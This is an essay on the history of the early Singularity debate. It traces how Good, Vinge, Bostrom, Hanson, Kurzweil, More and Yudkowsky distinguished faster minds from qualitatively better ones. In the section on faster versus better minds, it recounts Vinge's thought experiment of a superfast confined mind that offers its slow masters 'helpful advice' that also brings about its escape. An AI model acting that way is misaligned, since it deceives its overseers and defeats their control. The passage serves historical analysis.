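# Faster Thinking or Greater Intelligence: A Dispute in the Early Singularity Debate

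## What were futurists around 2000 arguing about?

Between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, a loose circle of programmers, science-fiction writers, philosophers and other futurists argued about how a mind more capable than any human mind might come into existence. Many of them were transhumanists. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines transhumanism as a movement holding that people can and should use technology to improve the human condition fundamentally, especially by eliminating ageing and enhancing their intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that radically outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He reports that many transhumanists, but not all, expected one to exist before 2050.

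Futurists around 2000 disagreed about how future minds would surpass human ones. One answer was that a humanlike mind would run much faster. The other was that a better kind of mind would have thoughts no human could reach in any length of time. The background to both answers is a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

### Good's machine and Vinge's Singularity

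Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, by which he meant a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument that made the paper famous is short:

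1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

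The fourth step does not follow directly from the third, because a machine might design better than any person and still be unable to design a machine better than itself. Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, then it is within the range of what people can design. A better designer than people can go beyond that range, and so can design something better than itself. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning holds for every later generation.

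Good defined an ultraintelligent machine only by what it can do, so a human-like mind running very fast would qualify if speed alone let it surpass everybody at everything. Good does not seem to have expected speed alone to be enough. In a remark collected on organism.earth, he supposed that computers would pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations going on at once. Brain cells are slow, but billions of them work together, and a machine that took one step at a time would have to make up for all of them.

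Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He dates his first printed piece on the subject, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, to an opinion column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The text that everybody later argued over was a paper he gave ten years afterwards at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he called this event the Singularity: "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word was not new. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann talking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. But von Neumann, as Vinge read him, was thinking of ordinary progress that keeps accelerating, whereas for Vinge superhuman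 intelligence was the essence of the thing. (Other writers have used the word for other things, which caused a good deal of confusion later.)

Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Somebody might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge thought he could estimate when it would happen. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge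 therefore committed to specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge used a comparison with animals to explain why greater intelligence would bring a break in history and not just more good inventions. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humanity as far behind as humanity has left the lower animals. The comparison does not settle whether the break would come from faster thinking or better thinking. Vinge describes the human advantage as one of speed, but it came from a new ability to model the world in the head, which faster natural selection would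 not have supplied. Someone who put their hopes in speed could cite how much faster people solve problems, and someone who put them in better minds could cite the new ability that made this possible.

### Amplifying people

Only one of Vinge's four routes involves building a thinking machine from scratch. He used an existing term, "Intelligence Amplification" (IA), for the work on networks and interfaces.

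The idea of amplifying intelligence goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) observed that testers had found nobody with an IQ above 200. He argued that waiting for a cleverer leader was therefore as futile as the Romans breeding stronger slaves. Engines had changed physical labour by giving a workman a thousand horsepower to direct, when his own muscles provide about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would let its user bring to a problem "an I.Q. of a million".

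Ashby's method for building an intelligence amplifier rests on the idea that intelligence is selection. Producing candidate answers is easy. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, spell out a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, but the air has no means of picking that equation out from the rubbish. An amplifier must therefore amplify selection. It can do this in two stages, in which the designer makes a small selection and the thing selected makes a larger one. For example, a man chooses between two plumbers he knows, a choice of one bit, and his secretary then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. The air example bears on the later dispute more directly than its participants usually noticed, because the air produces answers very fast but has no intelligence.

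Ashby's amplifier would have solved problems largely by itself, and today most people would call it an AI. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart, later known for inventing the computer mouse, moved the phrase closer to its present use. He wrote in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that people had jokingly suggested the name "intelligence amplifier" for what his study was after. He and his colleagues at first rejected the name because they did not aim to make people more intelligent, but they later accepted it on the condition that it did not imply an attempt to raise native human intelligence. The amplified intelligence belonged to a whole system, made up of a person together with language, tools, methods and training. To see how much tools alone matter, the team tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Their writing was slower and less precise, and Engelbart asked what sort of civilisation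 would have developed if people had never had anything easier to write with.

Vinge shared Engelbart's emphasis on tools but made larger claims for them. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He also thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than AI, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different version of the essay (Vinge, 1993), describes the projects he had in mind, which range from letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments to giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. He had hoped that IA would also be safer, but admitted that he could not show this, because amplified individuals might make "a rather sinister elite".

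Transhumanists extended the idea beyond tools. Bostrom lists cognition-enhancing drugs, brain implants and wearable computers among the ways to gradually augment a biological brain. IA in this wide sense means raising human intelligence, whether by tools, interfaces, drugs, genetics or implants, rather than building a separate AI.

### Where the argument took place

Good was an eminent academic, but Chalmers notes that Good's paper was little appreciated at the time and that later discussion took place mostly outside academia, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. Chalmers suspects that the subject's speculative nature put academics off.

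The busiest of the forums in the 1990s was the email list of the Extropians, a strand of transhumanism that had formed around the philosopher Max More. The economist Robin Hanson tried to organize a more focused debate there in September 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that thousands of conversations about the Singularity had ranged too widely to examine any one point critically. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and younger figures such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied to them. Vinge, the commenters and anyone else who wanted to join then debated the concept on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson left readers to judge how far the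 exercise had succeeded.

Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in the same year. Its FAQ, which reached version 2.1 in 2003, was the closest thing the movement had to a shared set of definitions. The FAQ is cautiously worded, and its entry on the Singularity reports that transhumanists differed widely over how probable Vinge's scenario was.

Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer then around twenty, was less cautious. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes how he intended to bring about the Singularity with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, each time using the intelligence it gained from the last redesign. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he estimated that it had to be done by then to come before nanotechnology weapons. He did not think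 those were the most likely dates. Unlike Vinge, he thought AI was easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence.

The plan called for an institution, and on 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky told prospective donors that the small charity's long-term purpose was to implement the Singularity directly. (The institute changed its name in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.) The SL4 mailing list had started a few months before the institute, on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they startle people, and the list was meant for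 people who were no longer startled by talk of superintelligence. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil opened KurzweilAI.net, a website with essays and a public forum, which brought the same questions to a wider readership.

### Faster chips and copied brains

Two ideas made speed seem the obvious way forward, and the first was Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. By the time of the debate, people used the term more loosely to mean that computing power, or computing power per dollar, doubled every eighteen months to two years. At the faster rate, computers would become about a thousand times as powerful in fifteen years.

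Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the expected speed of computers. The estimates commonly ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ instructions per second. The higher figure comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second, and ten instructions to represent the effect of one signal at one synapse. IBM expected its Blue Gene/L, due in 2005, to manage about 2 × 10¹⁴, more than the low estimate. The high estimate was 500 times that speed, a gap that nine more doublings would close in less than fourteen years. If the estimates were right, the hardware for a human mind was close, and hardware for a much faster one would follow as the doublings continued.

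These estimates were open to doubt, however. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where most participants expected machines as powerful as the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually suppose, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Moore's law also doesn't cover software. In August 2001, the Slashdot user mindpixel posted *Vinge and the Singularity*, which pointed readers to a New York Times profile of Vinge. One reader replied that progress in hardware had not brought progress in intelligence: "Computers are still stupid. They can now be stupid more quickly." According to another comment, nobody had an unintelligent program that would become intelligent on a faster processor.

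The second idea, uploading, was a way around this objection. Uploading means copying a particular human mind from its brain into a computer and running it there, so nobody has to invent the software. In the first version Bostrom describes, a machine scans the brain in enough detail to record how its neurons connect and how strong each connection is, perhaps by imaging it slice by slice under an electron microscope. Neuroscientists would also have to supply a working model of how each type of neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how it changes with learning. A powerful enough computer then carries out the same computations as the original brain. No one could do any of this in 2003, and some transhumanists doubted that anyone ever would.

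Suppose it worked, though, and the computer ran the copy a thousand times faster than the brain. In one day of outside time, the upload would experience a thousand days, or about two years and nine months. It would have the memories, habits and talents of the person it came from, and would differ only in speed. Vinge called such minds "weak superhumanity" and thought they were the lesser achievement. Others thought they would be enough to transform the world. The dispute was over whether a mind that thinks a thousand times faster is a thousand times more intelligent or only quicker.

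## What is the difference between a faster mind and a better one?

Vinge distinguished faster minds from better ones in a long parenthesis, while arguing about whether people could confine a superhuman machine. Drexler had proposed confining such machines physically or by rules, so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge thought physical confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. After some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. At that speed, five years for the prisoner would be a little over two and a half minutes for the masters.

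The prisoner in this story has ordinary human intelligence and a great deal of time. Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity", and transhumanists came to call it "weak superintelligence". "Weak" describes the mind and not its effect on other people, since the prisoner gets out. Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a millionfold speedup means tens of thousands of subjective years. He gave no reason at that point, but near the end of the essay he remarked that a mind whose capacity never grows cannot live forever, because within some thousands of years it would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. If that is the reason, running such a mind faster would only make it start repeating itself sooner.

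Strong superhumanity would take more than a faster clock for a mind of human ability. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether running a dog's mind extremely fast for "a thousand years of doggy living" would yield a single human insight. In the symposium paper, he added that a dog mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it first and then ran it fast. This remark, missing from the magazine version, shows that he thought speed could help, depending on how the mind was wired. He also toned down a complaint about his fellow futurists. In the symposium paper, he wrote that "most" speculations about superintelligence rest on the weak model, but in the magazine he wrote that "many" do.

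Vinge also separated speed from kind when he considered slow minds. He mentioned the far-fetched possibility of building a human-equivalent mind on hardware less powerful than a brain, if the builders accepted one that was "literally slow". By the same reasoning, a mind could be better than human in kind and still think more slowly than a person. Later definitions of strong superintelligence mostly exclude this case by also requiring speed.

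In the last part of the essay, Vinge suggested that strongly superhuman minds could communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of their egos, and their self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem. A human mind would gain none of this by running faster. But these features have more to do with communication and selfhood than with reasoning, and Vinge named no problem that a strongly superhuman mind could solve but a very fast human could not.

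When Vinge annotated the essay in 2003, he left the passage on weak and strong superhumanity unchanged. Elsewhere he added, half in jest, a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness (speed, bandwidth and memory). By this rule, a millionfold improvement in hardware brings only twice the gain of a thousandfold one. He proposed it while describing a future in which the Singularity never comes because programmers cannot manage the complexity of their software.

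### The view from inside

Vinge returned to weak superhumanity in September 1998, during the debate Hanson had organized on the Extropians list. Bostrom had proposed a scenario based on nanotechnology and uploading, but Hanson had set it aside because he believed Vinge disavowed it. Vinge replied that he had not dismissed uploading, which had the special advantage of avoiding most people's arguments that thinking machines are impossible (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). But its most conservative form, which changes only the clock speed, would produce only weak superhumanity. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would keep them within "the compass of the original blueprint". To the outside world, a form of superhumanity would still exist.

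The 1993 passage had not noted that whether a mind seems superhuman depends on who is observing it. Suppose a client gives research that would take a good scientist three years to an upload that thinks a thousand times faster than a human. The client has the result in a little over a day and reasonably regards the upload as superhuman, but the upload has lived through three years of ordinary work, with the usual dead ends.

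In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) later imagined a virtual society in which minds and surroundings speed up together, and asked whether its members would notice an intelligence explosion. He also supposed that outsiders could, for a while, record events inside and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. This suggests a rough test for telling a faster mind from a better one. A colleague who watched the upload's three years slowed down a thousandfold would see what looked like a person at work, and could follow each step. A better mind's work might be impossible to follow at any speed, as a film of somebody filling in a tax return would be for a dog.

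Three days after his post on uploads, Vinge wrote that the Singularity would very likely make a difference on the order of that between a chimpanzee and a human, or between a goldfish and a human. He also compared it with the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. He thought this change was too large to call the child only an enhanced embryo, though one could argue for that description.

Such comparisons don't measure quality, whereas speed has an obvious measure in the speedup factor. In the same debate, Yudkowsky projected what would happen if computers designed ever faster computers, then asked what would happen if the quality of thought improved as well. Hanson replied that it was not at all clear how improvements in "quality" were supposed to scale, so there was not much to discuss. Yudkowsky answered that he had called his projection pessimistic partly because it ignored "increases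 in intelligence rather than mere speed", but he did not supply a scale. Twelve years later Chalmers avoided the problem by assuming, for simplicity, that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to every system. He also assumed that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so that a gain in speed "with no other relevant changes" does not count as a gain in intelligence. That is a decision about how to use the word "intelligence", and it leaves open which other changes are relevant.

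### Two versions of a definition

A month before the debate, Bostrom circulated by email a draft entry for the transhumanists' FAQ. In *FAQ: Superintelligence*, Bostrom (1998) described weak superintelligence much as Vinge had, as a human-like brain running at a higher clock speed. He added that such a mind would see the world slowed down by the same factor. He defined strong superintelligence as an intellect that was both faster than a human brain and "qualitatively superior".

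In this draft, Vinge's question about the dog becomes a statement that no amount of speeding up a dog's brain will produce the equivalent of a human one. Bostrom was more guarded about extending the point to people. He reported that "some people think" there could be a strong superintelligence that no human brain could match at any speed. He warned that the distinction might not be "at all clear-cut", but gave no reason.

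In version 2.1, Bostrom (2003) kept the definitions almost unchanged but strengthened the case on both sides. He now suggested in his own voice that some kinds of smartness might be out of reach even for very fast human brains, "given their current capacities". He added that something as simple as larger or better-connected networks of neurons might be enough for some of these, while others might need a complete reorganization of the mind's architecture or new layers of cognition on top of the old ones.

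He also now had a reason for doubting the distinction, and it came from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, named after Alan Turing, is an idealized device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and a function is Turing computable if some such machine can work it out. Following the table takes no insight, so a person can do it with a pencil. Bostrom gives the argument in two sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

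1. A strong superintelligence is a physical system, so whatever it computes is physically computable.
2. According to Church's thesis, as Bostrom states it, everything physically computable is Turing computable.
3. A person who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could compute any Turing computable function.
4. So that person could compute whatever the strong superintelligence computes, and would differ from it only in how long the job took.

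The second step requires a stronger claim than many logicians mean by Church's thesis, which usually covers only what a person can calculate by following rules. Hutter calls the claim about all of nature a "strong/physical form" of the thesis and assumes it.

The third step assumes more than speed. The FAQ defines a weak superintelligence as a human intellect with a faster clock. Such an intellect also makes its mistakes a thousand times faster, and it has no more memory than before. Bostrom's calculator, by contrast, never errs and never runs out of paper. The argument therefore blurs the line between a strong superintelligence and a human with unlimited time, reliability and storage, but it doesn't quite do so for a human with extra speed alone. It also leaves open whether somebody who works through a calculation by hand has thereby had the thought.

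### Faster, bigger, smarter

The Singularity Institute's essay *What is the Singularity?* (2010) divided the ways of improving on a human brain into three kinds. The 2010 date comes from a blogger's repost. The Institute probably wrote the essay in the early 2000s, because it gives two gigahertz as the speed of current chips and cites "our" paper on the levels of organization in intelligence, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2002.

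"Faster" refers to the speed of thought. The Institute thought a speedup of at least a millionfold was physically possible, and calculated that a mind running at that speed would experience the time from Socrates to the present in under twenty-two hours. "Bigger" refers to the amount of computing a mind can draw on. People cannot enlarge their brains, but an AI could buy, rent or absorb computers across the internet until it had hundreds or thousands of times its original computing power. The Institute therefore criticized futurists who thought the critical moment would come when Moore's law made AI minds two or four times as fast as human ones. Hal Finney had made a related point in the 1998 debate. Vinge had remarked that machines would run simulations faster than brains do, and Finney added that the simulations could also be larger, more complex and more detailed.

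The Institute saw greater intelligence as the central issue and the hardest to discuss. It is easy to see that a neuron is slower than a transistor, but harder to compare the intelligence of two minds. The Institute insisted that this difficulty did not make smarter minds harder to build. It also thought that a single mind significantly smarter than any human could be would amount to a Singularity, even if it were nowhere near a million times faster than a person.

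After separating the three, the Institute linked two of them again. It said that speeding up a whole mind does not make it smarter, but adding processing power to "the cognitive processes underlying intelligence is a different matter". The essay gives no example, but chess provides one. If everything in a player's head ran ten times faster, she would have the same thoughts in the same order in a tenth of the time. If the game allowed her an hour, she could use the time saved to look further ahead, but each look would turn up what it would have turned up before. Suppose instead that her deliberation kept its old pace, and only the process that brings candidate moves to mind got ten times the processing power. A better move would occur to her at a glance. To herself and to observers, she would have become a better player, although only one part of her mind had been sped up.

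This makes weak superintelligence a rather special case, because it requires every process in the mind to speed up by the same factor. If some processes speed up more than others, the thoughts themselves may change. Hutter similarly concluded that whether anybody perceives an intelligence explosion depends on what is sped up. The idea also fits the theory behind the essay. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described general intelligence as a system of interdependent, specialized processes arranged in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. On this view, a designer could add computing power at one level and leave the rest alone.

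The Institute claimed only that more computing power might be enough to make the existing human brain genuinely smarter, and nobody knew whether it would. It compared humans with chimpanzees as evidence that large gains in smartness need not require enormous gains in speed or size.

### What smartness might consist of

The Institute's essay does not define smartness. Yudkowsky had tried to define it in a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, which he quoted in an email argument in December 1996. In that email, *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) measures a mind by four things: what it finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent, and what it can comprehend.

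He traced all four to "semantic primitives", the simplest units of meaning a mind works with. A printed word is such a unit for a fluent reader, but a child learning to read has to assemble it from letters. A mind's primitives determine what is simple to it in retrospect, and the ways it can manipulate them determine what is obvious to it. How the primitives fit together into larger structures determines what it can comprehend, and how it can manipulate those structures determines what it can invent.

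This definition does not include time, but time matters in a comparison Yudkowsky drew with complexity theory. He thought the gap between what a mind can invent and what it can comprehend was somewhat like the gap between P and NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem (as a polynomial), and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that easily. Checking a completed sudoku is much faster than filling one in, but anyone who can check a sudoku can also solve one, given enough time, by trying every possible grid. If the comparison holds, a fast enough mind could invent anything it could comprehend by producing candidates until it recognized a good one, which is Ashby's idea of intelligence as selection. Greater speed would let the mind try more candidates, but it would not expand what the mind could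 comprehend.

Yudkowsky's better mind moves that boundary. In what he called a Perceptual Transcend, the structures that one generation has to assemble become the primitives of the next. Whatever people could understand before becomes obvious in retrospect, and whatever they could invent becomes obvious. A mind one such step beyond ours would take in all human knowledge in a single flash, as people now take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with "a hell of a lot of computing power", since a program could automate the handling of structures until the mind treated them as units. He left open whether the new mind would also have qualitatively new types of thought, and he admitted that he had invented the idea in about thirty seconds. The Institute's later claim about processing power was a more modest version of this idea, that more computation at a low level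 might produce a better mind at a high one.

Yudkowsky had also considered the computability argument, seven years before it appeared in the FAQ. He wrote that human brains could simulate the new primitives only "through billions of years of labor", so the equivalence of all computers was "practically irrelevant". He and Bostrom do not contradict each other, because Bostrom was talking about what a person could do in principle. How much the equivalence matters in practice depends on the speedup. A mind running a million times faster would do a billion years of labour in a thousand years of outside time, which is still too long for most purposes.

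### Bostrom's three forms

By his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had replaced "weak" and "strong" with three terms. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence can do what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves with more of them or better organization. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, the EA Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. The words "in practice" allow for the computability argument, which Bostrom kept in a note.

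The idea of collective superintelligence was already part of the debate before it was added to the classification. In 1998 Damien Sullivan had told the Extropians that companies already produced things too complex for any one mind to grasp, such as the Boeing 747. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity had already happened. This is a problem for anyone who explains quality by comparing humans with animals, as Bostrom does, because people might owe their lead over other animals to working in huge groups and not to better brains. Bostrom answered that even isolated hunter-gatherer bands, which belong to no large collective, have skills that let them achieve far more than other animals.

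The reading group's notes compare the three forms to ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. They also question whether the collective form is a separate way of being more intelligent or just a means of becoming faster or better. A group benefits from its numbers only on work that can be divided, and its members lose time communicating. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. A group has more varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another. The quality form is subject to Hanson's old complaint that it is not obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean.

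The Institute's "bigger" can correspond to two of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. The extra hardware produces a collective if it runs more minds, and may produce a gain in quality if it goes into one mind's underlying processes.

Bostrom also gave a reason to think the boundaries between the three forms matter less in the long run. The forms differ in what he calls direct reach, because each is especially good at different tasks. But he thought each could eventually lead to the others, so all three have the same indirect reach. On this view, Vinge's fast prisoner could still design a greater mind, even though the prisoner's own mind would never become much greater. By Vinge's estimate, however, the prisoner would have only a few weeks of outside time to do so.

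## Why did some futurists stress speed and others quality?

The case for speed is older than Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought nanotechnology to a wide readership, Eric Drexler wrote that AI systems would one day do engineering about a million times faster than people. He reasoned that nerve signals travel at less than a hundred metres per second and electronic signals about a million times faster, so a device organized like a brain but made of electronic parts should think faster by roughly the same factor. It would do a year of an engineer's work in thirty-two seconds. Drexler's argument needed only an engineer of ordinary human ability working at that speed, so he did not have to explain what a better one would be like.

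The weak point is the phrase "organized like a brain", because somebody has to work out that organization first. Alexander Chislenko, one of the commenters in the 1998 debate, imagined that programmers could already model the intelligence of a small insect. Forty years later, with a million times the memory and processing speed, they could run a great many of these models very fast, but each would still have only an insect's intelligence.

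### Hanson's copied workers

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what uploading would do to an economy. He supposed that designing an intelligent system from scratch is among the hardest tasks people face, so computers might match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to think. Uploading avoids this difficulty, and he compared it to porting software. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how the program works.

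The comparison also explains why Hanson's uploads are no smarter than the people they come from. Engineers who do not understand the brain's larger organization cannot improve it much, but they can change the hardware that runs it and make more copies.

Hanson treated speed as something an upload would have to pay for. In his worked example, he assumed that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second to run at human speed, and that its builders have the mechanical nanocomputers Drexler had designed on paper. An upload could then live in a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall, some 260 times shorter than a person. The body would move about 260 times faster than a person's, and a brain that kept up with it would fit in its skull and draw about 16 watts. In air the upload would glow like Tinkerbell. An artificial sun could rise and set for it 260 times a day, or once every five and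 a half minutes. Hanson thought billions of these people could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling, but a billion of them would need 16 gigawatts, about as much as sixteen large nuclear reactors produce.

Running fast would have other drawbacks. Computers would seem slower and therefore less useful, messages would seem to take longer to arrive, and investments would seem to grow more slowly. At 5 per cent a year, an upload running at 260 times human speed would wait 260 subjective years for a 5 per cent return. The early uploads would also work mostly with ordinary people, on physical processes tuned to ordinary people, so Hanson thought that running very much faster "may not be worth the cost". Whole communities of uploads would gain by adopting a faster standard only when uploads made up a larger part of the economy.

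He expected copying to matter more. Suppose an upload who practises contract law is willing to make a copy of herself whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. A lender pays for the new brain and body, and the copy starts work at once because she needs no childhood or law school. The upload and her copies keep copying themselves this way until wages for contract lawyers fall close to the lowest wage that any one such upload will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remain are copies of one woman, even if she thinks no faster than she did before.

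Hanson therefore belongs only loosely with the advocates of speed. He stayed with humanlike minds because he could say something definite about them. They would want things, take jobs and borrow money much as people do, and economists have models of that behavior. He ended his scenario at the point where somebody learns to build human-level AI cheaply or to modify brains substantially, because he found it particularly hard to project any further.

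### Kurzweil's curves and More's surge

By speed, Kurzweil usually meant the pace of historical change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay on his website, he predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Drexler's figure of a million referred instead to how fast a mind runs. Either claim could be true without the other. Good tools might let millions of ordinary people change the world very quickly, and a very fast mind might change little if it spent centuries of thinking time on chess.

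Kurzweil connected speed and quality through computing power. Its price had fallen for about a century, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. His best reason for trusting this trend was that it had already continued through four kinds of hardware, so it need not end when chips reached their limits. He extended it to estimate when a computer of a given price would match the brain.

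Kurzweil also had an answer to the objection that faster hardware does not supply the software. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) follows its chapter on matching the brain's computing capacity with one on reverse-engineering the brain to get the software of intelligence. He thus used the curve to predict the timing and relied on the brain for the design. He called the fifth of his six epochs of evolution the merger of human technology with human intelligence. Reason (2007) reported that AIs do not take over the world in Kurzweil's Singularity.

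In February 2002 KurzweilAI.net published an exchange between Kurzweil and Max More, who preferred the term "surge". More meant that technology would keep accelerating and would bring people to a posthuman condition within a historically short time, but with no sudden break and nothing going to infinity. He had already used the word in the 1998 debate, where he accepted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI, since somebody need only speed up the processing. But a very fast human-level mind would still have to wait for its experiments to finish, and would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. More thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world. Millions of them working together would bring impressively fast improvements, though still not a discontinuity.

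Kurzweil and More held similar views. Both expected superintelligence and hoped to share in it, and Kurzweil later thanked More for reviewing his 2005 book. Where they differed on speed, they disagreed about what sets the pace. Kurzweil inferred it from trends in technology. More thought that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organizations. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work.

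They also differed over how soon superior minds would follow human-level ones. Kurzweil held that a machine with the full range of human abilities would soon pass us, because it would also have a machine's speed, exact memory and ability to share what it had learned. On this question More, who was sceptical about sudden change, put more weight on quality. He replied to arguments of this type that people already have human-level intelligence, and human cognitive scientists had not yet made anybody smarter. He saw no reason why AIs should do better without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

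The third difference was over how much depended on human choice. One worry in the exchange was that "passive Singularitarians" would wait for the Singularity as some Christians wait for the Rapture. In More's surge, people have to bring about the posthuman future, and they might fail. Kurzweil left less room for failure. His 2005 book has a section headed "The Inevitability of a Transformed Future" and another that presents the Singularity as an economic imperative. But in a section on what he called fine-grained relinquishment, he left room for choices about particular dangers.

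### Yudkowsky's reason for putting intelligence first

Yudkowsky's best argument for quality was that intelligence produces all the other technologies that excited futurists. People invented faster chips by thinking, and they would have to invent nanotechnology and uploading the same way. A technology that improved thinking would therefore improve the source of all these inventions, whereas a faster chip was just one of them.

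Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote a good deal about speed, because it was the part of his case that needed the fewest assumptions. In the emails that Finney and colleagues exchanged in September 1998, he told Hanson that his scenario of computers designing ever faster computers was a "least-case argument", and he put the argument from nanotechnology and uploading in the same class. A reader who doubts that minds can be better than human in kind may still grant that a human-equivalent mind could run on a faster machine. If that alone is enough to take progress out of human hands, the reader can accept the main conclusion without accepting any claim about quality.

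Yudkowsky thought the world already had enough computers and lacked only the design for an intelligence, whereas Kurzweil thought it had to wait for computing power to match the brain's. Given computing power equal to one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, Yudkowsky believed he could have an intelligence of "transhuman technological and scientific capabilities" running within five years. With less power, such as a substantial fraction of the internet of 1998, it might take ten. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

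Nobody gave Yudkowsky the project, so his estimate went untested. On a later page of his website, he dismissed everything he had written up to 2002 as "completely obsolete". He still emphasized intelligence on that page, describing the issue as technology breaking the upper bound on how smart minds can be and adding that his kind of Singularity "has little to do with Moore's Law". But he also continued to argue from speed. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author Nate Soares say that, on existing hardware, machine superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. They add that such minds would have to wait for some physical experiments, but that the delay would probably not hinder them much.

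### How "Singularity" came to mean fast change

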